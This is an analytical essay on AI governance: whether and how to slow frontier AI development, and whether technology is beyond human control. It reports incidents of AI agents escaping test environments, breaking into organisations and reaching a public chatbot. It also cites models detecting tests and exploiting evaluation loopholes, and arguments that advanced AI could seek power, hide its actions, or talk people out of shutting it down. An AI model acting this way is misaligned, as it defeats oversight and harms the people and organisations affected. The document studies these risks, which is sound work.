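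as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. This doesn't contradict the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which found that AI research was not yet self-sustaining, because that calibration describes today's partly automated research.

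The 17-month estimate is not very reliable. In two of the three areas, the range of likely values for the return to research includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when some of them duplicate each other's work. As Chan and colleagues mention, the likely explanation is that computing power grew at the same time and the estimate of λ includes some of its effect. If the formula continued to hold, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real limits rule this out.

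They also acknowledge that AI might speed up safety research, and that nobody knows how much progress would be slowed by limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, or training runs that take three months or more.

Because companies hold most of the missing data, the paper wants governments to consider making them report it.

| Question | What companies would disclose |
|---|---|
| How likely is an intelligence explosion? | How far computing power, data, difficult tasks and slow processes hold research back, and how spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers |
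| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving |
| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to use AI more widely in research, where AI affects important decisions, who oversees it, and what incidents have occurred |

The paper says governments should also prepare limits. They could require good monitoring before a company continues, cap how much capability may increase in a given period, and make companies run some AI research on networks with no outside connection. They could also develop ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest. The paper warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

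The proposals are sensible but incomplete. The paper doesn't specify how large the cap should be or what evidence should trigger it, and it acknowledges that even defining the start of an intelligence explosion is tricky. The case for disclosure is much stronger than the case for any particular limit, because disclosure would be useful even if no explosion happened.

### Bans on superintelligence

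In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The definition is a problem because it leaves unclear when the ban would apply. Some people would say today's best models already match humans at a broad range of tasks, so the ban might take effect at once, but a court that read the definition narrowly might never apply the ban. The timing also depends heavily on whether AI has to match people or exceed them.

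The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules. Government delay would then hold back the companies, whereas it usually leaves the public unprotected. Companies would have a strong reason to help the agency get started, but opponents of AI would have an equally strong reason to obstruct it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

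A national ban can't stop foreign developers. Researchers have therefore drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model is among the most powerful. Since the two governments don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

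Tracking chips is realistic because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Better methods are harder to control than chips, and they would make any fixed limit on computing operations less effective each year. The draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A few people with a modest number of chips could do some of that research in secret, so inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

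### Advancing defences first

Differential development doesn't need a treaty, because a country that repairs its software and stockpiles vaccines is safer even if its rivals race ahead. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes slowing AI partly as a way to allow time for such precautions, including better security around biology laboratories.

AI helps some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues expect cyberdefence to keep up better than biodefence because attackers and defenders both work digitally. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Governments can therefore do most good by paying early for the slow, physical parts of a defence. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes, tax incentives, access to computing power and promises to buy a product if somebody develops it.

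The main difficulty is that the same ability often helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in a browser helps the browser's maker and also anyone who wants to attack its users. Choosing which models get built affects both uses, but a regulator can favor defenders by letting them use a model first. Weeks of early access help a company that can repair its software in days, but do very little for a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

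### What happened when companies paused

Two companies slowed parts of their own work in 2026.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; the second began on 28 August | Little, since no evaluator was embedded |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's November post gives no restart date | Little at first; four outside groups from 16 November |
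| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Embedded evaluators had begun work |

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and the company moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The dates in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) show that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the large run started, so the pause can't have delayed its products much. OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got out of a training task and reached a public chatbot. It said this pause had a real competitive cost but didn't publish a figure.

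Anthropic said it delayed the model to protect its weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). It said the delay was not a response to a safety incident. Dozens of technical staff had moved to this and other safety work by the end of November, and InfoCom reports that more than 100 others were to follow. If the time horizon doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than that, because its existing models can go on doing research in the meantime.

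Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real. In November, OpenAI gave four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some training data, source code and unfinished versions of models. Apollo has six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it can't cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the access "like an employee's" that Altman promised in September. The groups are mainly studying whether models deceive or resist their developers. To verify a pause, someone would also have to monitor how the company was using its chips.

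The pauses show that a frontier company can stop some work on its own for a few weeks and survive, but they provide little evidence about a slowdown of a year or more.

### Would rivals carry on?

The July letter's signers acknowledged that no company can slow down alone for long, which Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever its rival does, so only outside enforcement can slow both. But if each company would slow down provided that the other did, the problem is trust, and reliable inspection might be enough. OpenAI's complaint that it makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards fits the second case better. Companies probably differ, and a single one that prefers to race could spoil an arrangement based on trust. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may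 look like a cartel.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company set itself a speed limit, with an exception if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for one company, but if every company thinks its rivals are less cautious, nobody slows down, so an outside body would have to decide when the exception applies.

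Other countries are a harder problem. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If Chinese developers are four months behind and keep doubling their models' time horizon every four months, while American developers slow to a doubling every eight, the Chinese developers would catch up after eight months.

That calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since it is easier to follow a leader than to overtake one. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so slowing American development would also slow theirs. Amodei would widen the gap by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and stopping companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures could buy time for a moderate slowdown, but they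 would also make China less willing to join the global agreement in his third step, which a long slowdown would require.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may be good to start with domestic rules, even though its larger plan starts with international ones. This makes sense while American companies lead, because other governments are unlikely to accept limits that the United States doesn't impose at home.

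### Would progress catch up afterwards?

A pause in training may only store up progress for later, which could make the next step more dangerous. If the computing power available for the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the first model after a two-year pause could use about 180 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it (4.5² × 3²). Without the pause, AI would reach the same level at about the same time, but people would see several models in between and learn from their failures.

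In practice the jump would be smaller. Companies buy chips to earn money from better models, so they would order fewer during a long pause. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which methods work. Most importantly, a government can lift the limit in stages, so that developers can't use all their stored computing power at once. A speed limit avoids the problem while it lasts, which is a good reason to prefer it to a pause of several years. The brief pauses of 2026 don't create this problem, because six weeks of growth at these rates adds only about a third.

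### What would delay cost?

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 20 million more deaths. That is about 0.25% of the people alive today. Counting only their lives, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

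The assumption that AI could prevent a third of all deaths is generous, and people who think extinction very unlikely can still reasonably reject the trade. But a limit on frontier models wouldn't stop doctors and biologists from using existing ones, and clinical trials would take years with or without a limit. Delay would therefore still do harm, but probably less than estimated.

A delay also achieves nothing if nobody uses the extra time. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. No leading company paused, and Amodei argues that a pause would have been wasted anyway, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes an extra year or two would be valuable now, because current models sometimes deceive people and attack computers.

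The same argument applies to governments. Congress had not agreed on a frontier AI law four years after ChatGPT's release, so another six months might not produce one. A slowdown is more useful if it ends when a specific task is complete, as the Asilomar moratorium ended with rules for laboratories. For instance, developers could be required to wait until an agency had tests for AI models' hacking ability and staff to run them. The government would also need a deadline, or the wait could last for years.

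### Could faster growth be safer?

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology can lower the total risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Suppose technology at level A brings a risk of δ(A) each year. The chance of surviving is e^(−H), where

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

The faster technology advances, the less time people spend at each dangerous level, and the smaller H is. If a civilisation stops at a level where some risk remains every year, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

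This holds if the risk depends on what technology exists, but the result can reverse if the risk depends on how fast technology changes. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 50 years at the present speed, with a risk of 1 percent a year.

| Speed | Annual risk | Length of the stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 1% | 50 years | 39% |
| Twice as fast, annual risk unchanged | 1% | 25 years | 22% |
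| Twice as fast, annual risk doubles | 2% | 25 years | 39% |
| Twice as fast, annual risk quadruples | 4% | 25 years | 63% |

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's other argument uses a model in which policy can trade some consumption for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Annual risk rises at first and later falls, much as air pollution did in many industrial countries. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

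The argument depends on policy responding as soon as people want more safety, but regulatory lag delays that response. Suppose annual risk starts at 0.5 percent and doubles each time the technology does, until a law removes the danger after six years. If the technology doubles every three years, the total risk is about 6 percent. If it doubles every 18 months, the total is about 15 percent, because people spend the same six years unprotected against a more dangerous technology.

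Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds enough danger. Both conditions may hold for frontier AI, so their model is a poor argument against slowing it temporarily, though a better one against halting it permanently. After a permanent halt, people could still misuse existing models, and everyone might lack the defences that better models could provide.

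### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration opposes a slowdown. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By "it" he meant superintelligence, a term he uses for AI in general. He has also argued that strict rules could let China catch up. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to be more willing to regulate AI, but Trump could veto any bill that limits the pace of development.

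China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The hostility was predictable, since the essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. The two sides also agreed to keep discussing AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit training or give anyone the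 right to inspect a data centre.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. A limit on AI would need a similarly reliable way to count chips and check what they are used for, and developing one is a large part of the July letter's request to governments.

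## When is technology beyond human control, and when does it only seem so?

Any plan to slow AI assumes that someone can still control it. Long before AI companies existed, several writers doubted that anyone could control technology at all. The extreme form of this doubt is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. If that is true of AI, a limit on the pace of development or a treaty will fail however well governments draft it.

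### The classic arguments

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case that technology is beyond human control. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have rationally worked out to be as efficient as possible, whether in a factory, an army or an advertising agency. He argued that once calculation shows which method is most efficient, nobody really chooses it, and technical progress becomes "self-directing". A manager who prefers a less efficient method for human reasons loses to one who doesn't. Ellul also thought that technique keeps growing because each new method creates problems that only further methods can solve. But he denied that this was inevitable, writing in a foreword to the American edition that events could still take another course, for instance if enough people became aware of the danger.

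Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, broke the idea of technology beyond human control into parts in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). One part is technological drift, in which many people make small, sensible decisions whose unintended consequences add up to a result for society that nobody chose. Another is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school might buy software that scores multiple-choice tests and then begin to teach mainly what such tests can measure.

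In a 1969 article on "technological momentum", the historian Thomas Hughes described something similar in German industry. Before the First World War, the chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. After the war it needed a new use for its engineers, equipment and skills, so it applied them to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost more than imported oil, but in December 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed a price for it in a contract with IG Farben, which BASF had joined by then. Hughes thought that society can shape a young technology fairly easily, but that a mature one has many investors, workers and experts who resist changes to it. He did not think this momentum made a technology unstoppable. His idea is close to the entrenchment in the Collingridge dilemma.

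In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, discussed a program that had learned to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel, at checkers. He worried that people might understand such a machine in principle, but too slowly to correct it in time, as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. He concluded that before people start a fast machine, they have to make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and can only carry out what people have put into it. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but Wiener's argument applies to any fast machine with a badly stated purpose, even if it has no will.

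In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman argues that liberal constitutions expect legislatures to deliberate slowly and executives to act quickly, so power moves to the executive when society speeds up. American AI policy in 2026 fits this well, since executive orders and export controls took days or weeks while bills waited in committee. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), Hartmut Rosa argues that democratic decisions take time because people have to organise, argue and compromise, and that this gets harder as societies become more diverse. Politics then falls behind technology and the economy, he argues, and can only react to them. Rosa's argument is a general form of the pacing problem and has the same weakness, since a parliament doesn't have to move as fast as the stock market to govern it.

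### Who made the choices?

Critics of determinism object that when people say "technology" did something, they usually leave out the person or organisation that did it. The historian David Noble gave a well-known example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. They could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or have office staff program the tool with numbers, a method called numerical control. The US Air Force paid for numerical control, and Noble argues that managers liked it because it took control away from the shop floor. A follower of Ellul could reply that it won because it was better at making complicated aircraft parts, and both explanations may be partly true.

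*Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) examines a more recent case, the trial of Google's drone delivery company, Wing, in Canberra, Australia. Wing told governments that the question was "not if drones will be a part of our future" but how to manage them, and local officials repeated this in their own documents. In the suburb of Bonython, only 164 of about 4,000 residents could order deliveries during the trial, but everyone nearby had to listen to the drones. Residents campaigned against them and obtained more than a thousand pages of government records. A parliamentary inquiry and new regulations followed, and Wing left Canberra in 2023.

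Delivery drones were not inevitable in Canberra. But Wing had already built a larger business in Logan, Queensland, so the Canberra residents did not show that people could stop delivery drones in general. The study also covers only one case, and the harm was loud and local, which made it easier to organise against than most risks from AI.

The people who make decisions about AI are easy to identify, too. A few companies decide what to train and how, and governments decide which chips can be sold abroad and whether a developer needs permission. The company pauses of 2026 show that training can stop when executives decide to stop it. But identifying who made a decision doesn't prove that they were free to make a different one. Ellul expected every firm to pick the most efficient method because firms that didn't would lose to competitors, so his critics also have to show that someone could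 choose differently and survive.

In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against starting up a finished nuclear power station, and Austria has never generated nuclear power. This is hard to reconcile with strict technological determinism. But one country's refusal can't remove the risk, since Austria's neighbours have reactors and a serious accident at one of them would affect Austria too.

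### Five meanings of "out of control"

People who say that AI is out of control can mean at least five different things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | An older example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the overall result | A traffic jam | Most of those involved would prefer another result and would act differently if others did |
| Events outrun human reaction | A trading program that runs wild | Serious harm happens before people can notice and respond |
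| Nobody understands the system | Complex mortgage securities before 2008 | Experts can't predict how it will behave in new conditions |
| Leaving has become too costly | Cars in suburbs without public transport | Doing without it would cost more than most people would accept, even with years to prepare |
| The system acts against instructions | Few outside AI, apart from ordinary faults | Records of what people told it, what it did, and whether it could have obeyed |

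Only some of these rule out regulation. A traffic jam, for instance, is a result nobody wanted, but a city can reduce it with a toll.

### Did anyone choose the pace of AI?

There is fairly good evidence that nobody chose the present pace of AI development as a whole. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow down together, and the heads of competing companies say they would rather go slower if their rivals did too. The executives may be exaggerating, because if they profit from the race, they have a reason to blame it on others.

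Whether countries are stuck in an AI race depends on what each expects to gain from racing. Suppose a country that races alone gains an advantage worth 10 units but runs a risk p of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 100. Racing is then worth 10 − 100p. If p is 5 percent, racing is worth 5 and the country will break any moratorium. If p is 20 percent, racing is worth −10, and the country would rather keep the moratorium as long as it trusts the other side to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine this kind of choice. It finds signs that states expect increasing harm from losing control, which makes a joint moratorium on superintelligence more likely to be in their own interest. Because this shift is in what states perceive, better evidence about the danger could by itself help to end a race.

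*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a result nobody chose could become permanent. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did the work more cheaply, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose less by ignoring its citizens, as is true of some governments with large oil revenues. The effects would spread, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect workers. This could happen even if every step looked sensible to whoever took it and no AI disobeyed anyone.

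The argument has a gap, since most retired people do no paid work and democratic governments still treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less when the voters have no economic power. That may be right, but there are few historical tests of it, because every democracy so far has needed its people's labour.

To establish that disempowerment has begun, researchers would have to find a falling share of national income going to workers, governments relying on AI companies for revenue, and important decisions that no person can overrule. They would also have to show that AI was the cause, since workers' share has fallen before for other reasons. The evidence so far doesn't show much of this. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on jobs, which is evidence that disempowerment hasn't got far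 but doesn't show that it won't happen.

### Do events outrun people?

This claim is the easiest to test, because investigators can compare how fast events happened with how fast people could respond. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to stock exchanges. The firm lost more than $460 million in the 45 minutes its staff took to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff therefore had enough time to respond before trading began, even though they were too slow once it had.

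The incidents of 2026 established that cyberattacks by AI agents are beyond human control, because the attacks were over before any regulator could have stepped in. Agents also do far more work than their supervisors can review.

Speed is partly a design decision, though. A developer can make agents wait for approval before they contact an outside computer, or build a stop that works without a human. Wiener would probably have accepted this as a way to correct a machine in time, although an automatic stop only catches problems its designers thought of. Slower effects of AI, such as those on jobs or schools, leave people time to react. If governments respond late to these, it is for the usual political reasons.

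### Does anyone understand the models?

Nobody can fully explain why a frontier model gives a particular answer. Developers train it on vast amounts of data instead of writing its rules, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what happens inside it. Nat Purser, who works on independent verification of AI, told AP that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

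People control many things they can't explain, because control depends more on prediction than on explanation. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846, but scientists still don't completely understand how it works. Anaesthetists manage because they can predict what a given dose will do and have experience with very many patients.

Frontier models are also less predictable. Companies can forecast fairly well how far extra computing power will raise a model's average scores, but they are much worse at forecasting which particular abilities or unwanted behaviours it will have. They also replace models every few months, which leaves little time to build a record of how each one behaves. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. This is a more serious problem because, if a model behaves differently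 when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. So the claim is partly true. Experts know roughly what these models can do but can't guarantee what they will do in new conditions, which is what a licensing agency would most like to know.

### Has leaving become too costly?

At one of the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public. He is right that nobody can take back published knowledge. But training a frontier model also requires a great many advanced chips, which governments can count and restrict.

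Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in 2023 and the suspension of Anthropic's newest models in 2026 were accidental tests of how much people depend on particular products. Neither interruption caused a crisis, but people could switch to another model or go back to how they had worked a few months earlier. We can infer little from these cases about a company whose staff have forgotten how to do the work themselves, or about dependence on AI as a whole.

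Winner proposed that people deliberately disconnect parts of a technological system for a while to learn how much they depend on it, which he called "epistemological Luddism". A hospital or bank could work without AI for a week each year and record what went wrong. Such trials would be especially useful at the AI companies, where models already write most of the code. If reviewers can't keep up, a company may decide that code only needs to pass automatic tests. That would be reverse adaptation, since the company would have changed its standard to suit what the models can produce.

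At present, withdrawing from AI seems harmful mainly because of competition and money, not because people depend on AI in daily life. AP reports that President Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. A crash in AI shares would hurt people who have never used a chatbot. But the harm depends on how a country withdraws. Each country would lose much less by withdrawing slowly and jointly with others than by withdrawing suddenly and alone, so the claim is not yet true of AI in general, though it becomes more plausible as companies spend more on data centres.

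### Do AI systems act against instructions?

The 2026 incidents are evidence that AI agents can act outside human control. Agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and others got out of closed test environments. Whether they disobeyed is debatable, because some were doing hacking exercises and their instructions may not have ruled out every unacceptable method. This excuse is weaker for an agent that gets past a barrier whose purpose is obvious.

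The people responsible did regain control. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" only for AI that operates outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It judged in February that current models lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. None of the incidents since then meets that definition, but they showed that some behaviour that could lead to a lasting loss of control already happens outside artificial demonstrations.

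*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that "checkpoints", such as the decision to give an AI access to weapons or to shut it down, are not a convincing safeguard once AI is far more capable than people, because such an AI could get access by hacking or talk people out of stopping it. This challenges the common view that people will have many more chances to intervene before anything irreversible happens. If so, the useful checkpoints come earlier, during training and testing, when people can still control the AI. That supports early regulation and contradicts the idea that people have already lost control.

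### How fast do people think AI is moving?

Many people feel that AI is getting out of control, whether or not it is. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Around eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

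The result was probably not just a reaction to that summer's incidents. Seven months earlier, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16 percent answered "not sure" in the earlier one, while the later figures add up to almost 100 percent without that answer. Still, opinion would probably have changed more if it had followed events closely.

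These polls measure unease, not how fast AI is improving. Someone may say AI is moving too fast because of a cyberattack, a child's homework or a job. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and most think the United States has to develop it faster than China. Many apparently want AI to develop more slowly but also want the United States to outpace China, and governments face the same conflict.

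Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is right that no single truck driver can decide how fast AI develops, but that doesn't mean Congress can't do anything either. Much of the feeling that technology is out of control may come from people assuming that nobody can control it because they can't control it themselves.

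### Paul Christiano's warning

Some experts feel the same loss of control for more technical reasons. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three.

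He gives two reasons. Companies may soon fully automate AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion. They also train agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. If companies build superintelligence before solving the second problem, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and says "most people could die".

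The reasoning is clear, but its first step is uncertain. Christiano writes that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it doubled about 14 times in those nine years. In the average estimate by Chan and colleagues, 14 doublings, each faster than the last, would take over 18 months. Six months is possible if automation also makes the first doubling three times as fast, so Christiano's scenario is at the fast end of a range already hard to support with data. He says his percentages express a belief and don't come from a model.

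Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano went further in a Toronto lecture in November, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If an AI accident has a chance p of killing people before anything else does, cancer's share falls to about 0.25 × (1 − p), so AI becomes the more likely cause once p is above 20 percent. The September figure of 15 percent over three years is too low, especially as a loss of control might not kill everyone. The claim makes sense only if the danger continues for years afterwards or if Christiano has become more pessimistic.

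He may have raised his estimate. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" for problems within a year that would leave people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally. This figure includes collateral damage, which the 4 percent did not, so the two don't show a fivefold rise in the same risk. Wilkins also presents a "coin flip" as perhaps the best odds available, but in the lecture that figure applied only to building AI as fast and as carelessly as possible.

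Wilkins doubts Christiano's warning because Christiano stays on the board of a company whose products he thinks could kill people. But staying on the board is weak evidence that the danger isn't real, since a person who expects an accident may reasonably want to be where the safety decisions are made.

Other sceptics say that fear of AI comes from films, or that people who predict disaster invent the mechanism when asked for one. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects such arguments from public debates, along with the opposite complaint that people are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet. Theusch did bring up *The Terminator*. But a film can explain why somebody worries without showing that the worry is wrong, and Christiano does describe a mechanism. Sceptics have a better argument when they question the steps in that mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues found that AI research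 was probably not yet speeding itself up without outside help, and agents that cheat on a test may still be far from able to hold on to power against determined opposition.

### Does a belief in inevitability weaken regulation?

Critics of technological determinism often add that believing in it makes it come true. If people think nobody can influence AI, they won't try, and companies will do as they like. Zenz and Powles make this argument about drones. It is plausible, but people repeat it about AI more confidently than the evidence warrants.

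The closest support comes from legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate hearings where Dally spoke and finds that industry witnesses often described AI as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that pausing it was not feasible. Yet in September 2023 he and Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. A belief in inevitability seems to have discouraged him from slowing AI, but not from regulating it. A qualitative study like this can't establish whether the belief caused his position on a pause or gave him a convenient reason for it.

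Many Americans expect advanced AI and still want strict rules for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 75 percent thought somebody would develop AI as good as human experts, and nearly three quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. If that means about 73 percent, at least 48 percent held both views. Respondents who knew the most about AI were the most likely to expect AI this capable, and they also leaned more towards strong regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which may have affected its questions, and respondents who expected such AI did not necessarily think it inevitable.

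Fear of losing control doesn't seem to make people give up on rules. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who thought current rules were too lax had a 59.8 percent probability of being strongly concerned that AI was becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 percent for those who found the rules appropriate. This is only a correlation, and either view could influence the other.

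Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and showed some of them a fictional political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Statements that were not purely pessimistic lowered the share willing to sign a petition by about 3 points. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did.

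Research on jobs also shows a gap between wanting a rule and doing something about it. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics about technology. In follow-up experiments, people who read about a future with fewer jobs became less willing to take part in decisions about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. But *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people who see AI as a replacement for workers are more in favour of taxing and regulating it. Both results can be true, because believing that AI replaces workers may make people want more regulation but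 expect less from asking for it.

Telling people that a threat is close doesn't reliably mobilise them. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, others in 2030 and others in 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the date hardly changed which policies they wanted.

None of these studies measures how telling people that AI's course is already fixed affects what they want the government to do. A direct test would randomly assign people to read that AI's development is inevitable, that it is likely, or that governments can change it, while keeping the described dangers the same. It would record their support for particular rules and whether they contacted a representative. *Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, planned for climate change, to test whether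 calling inaction natural makes people more fatalistic.

In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin reported that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it had taken effect than they had shortly before. People seem to grow more accepting of what they can no longer avoid. This could lead them to accept AI that they think is coming anyway, but it could equally lead them, and perhaps AI companies, to accept a law that limits AI once the law is in force.
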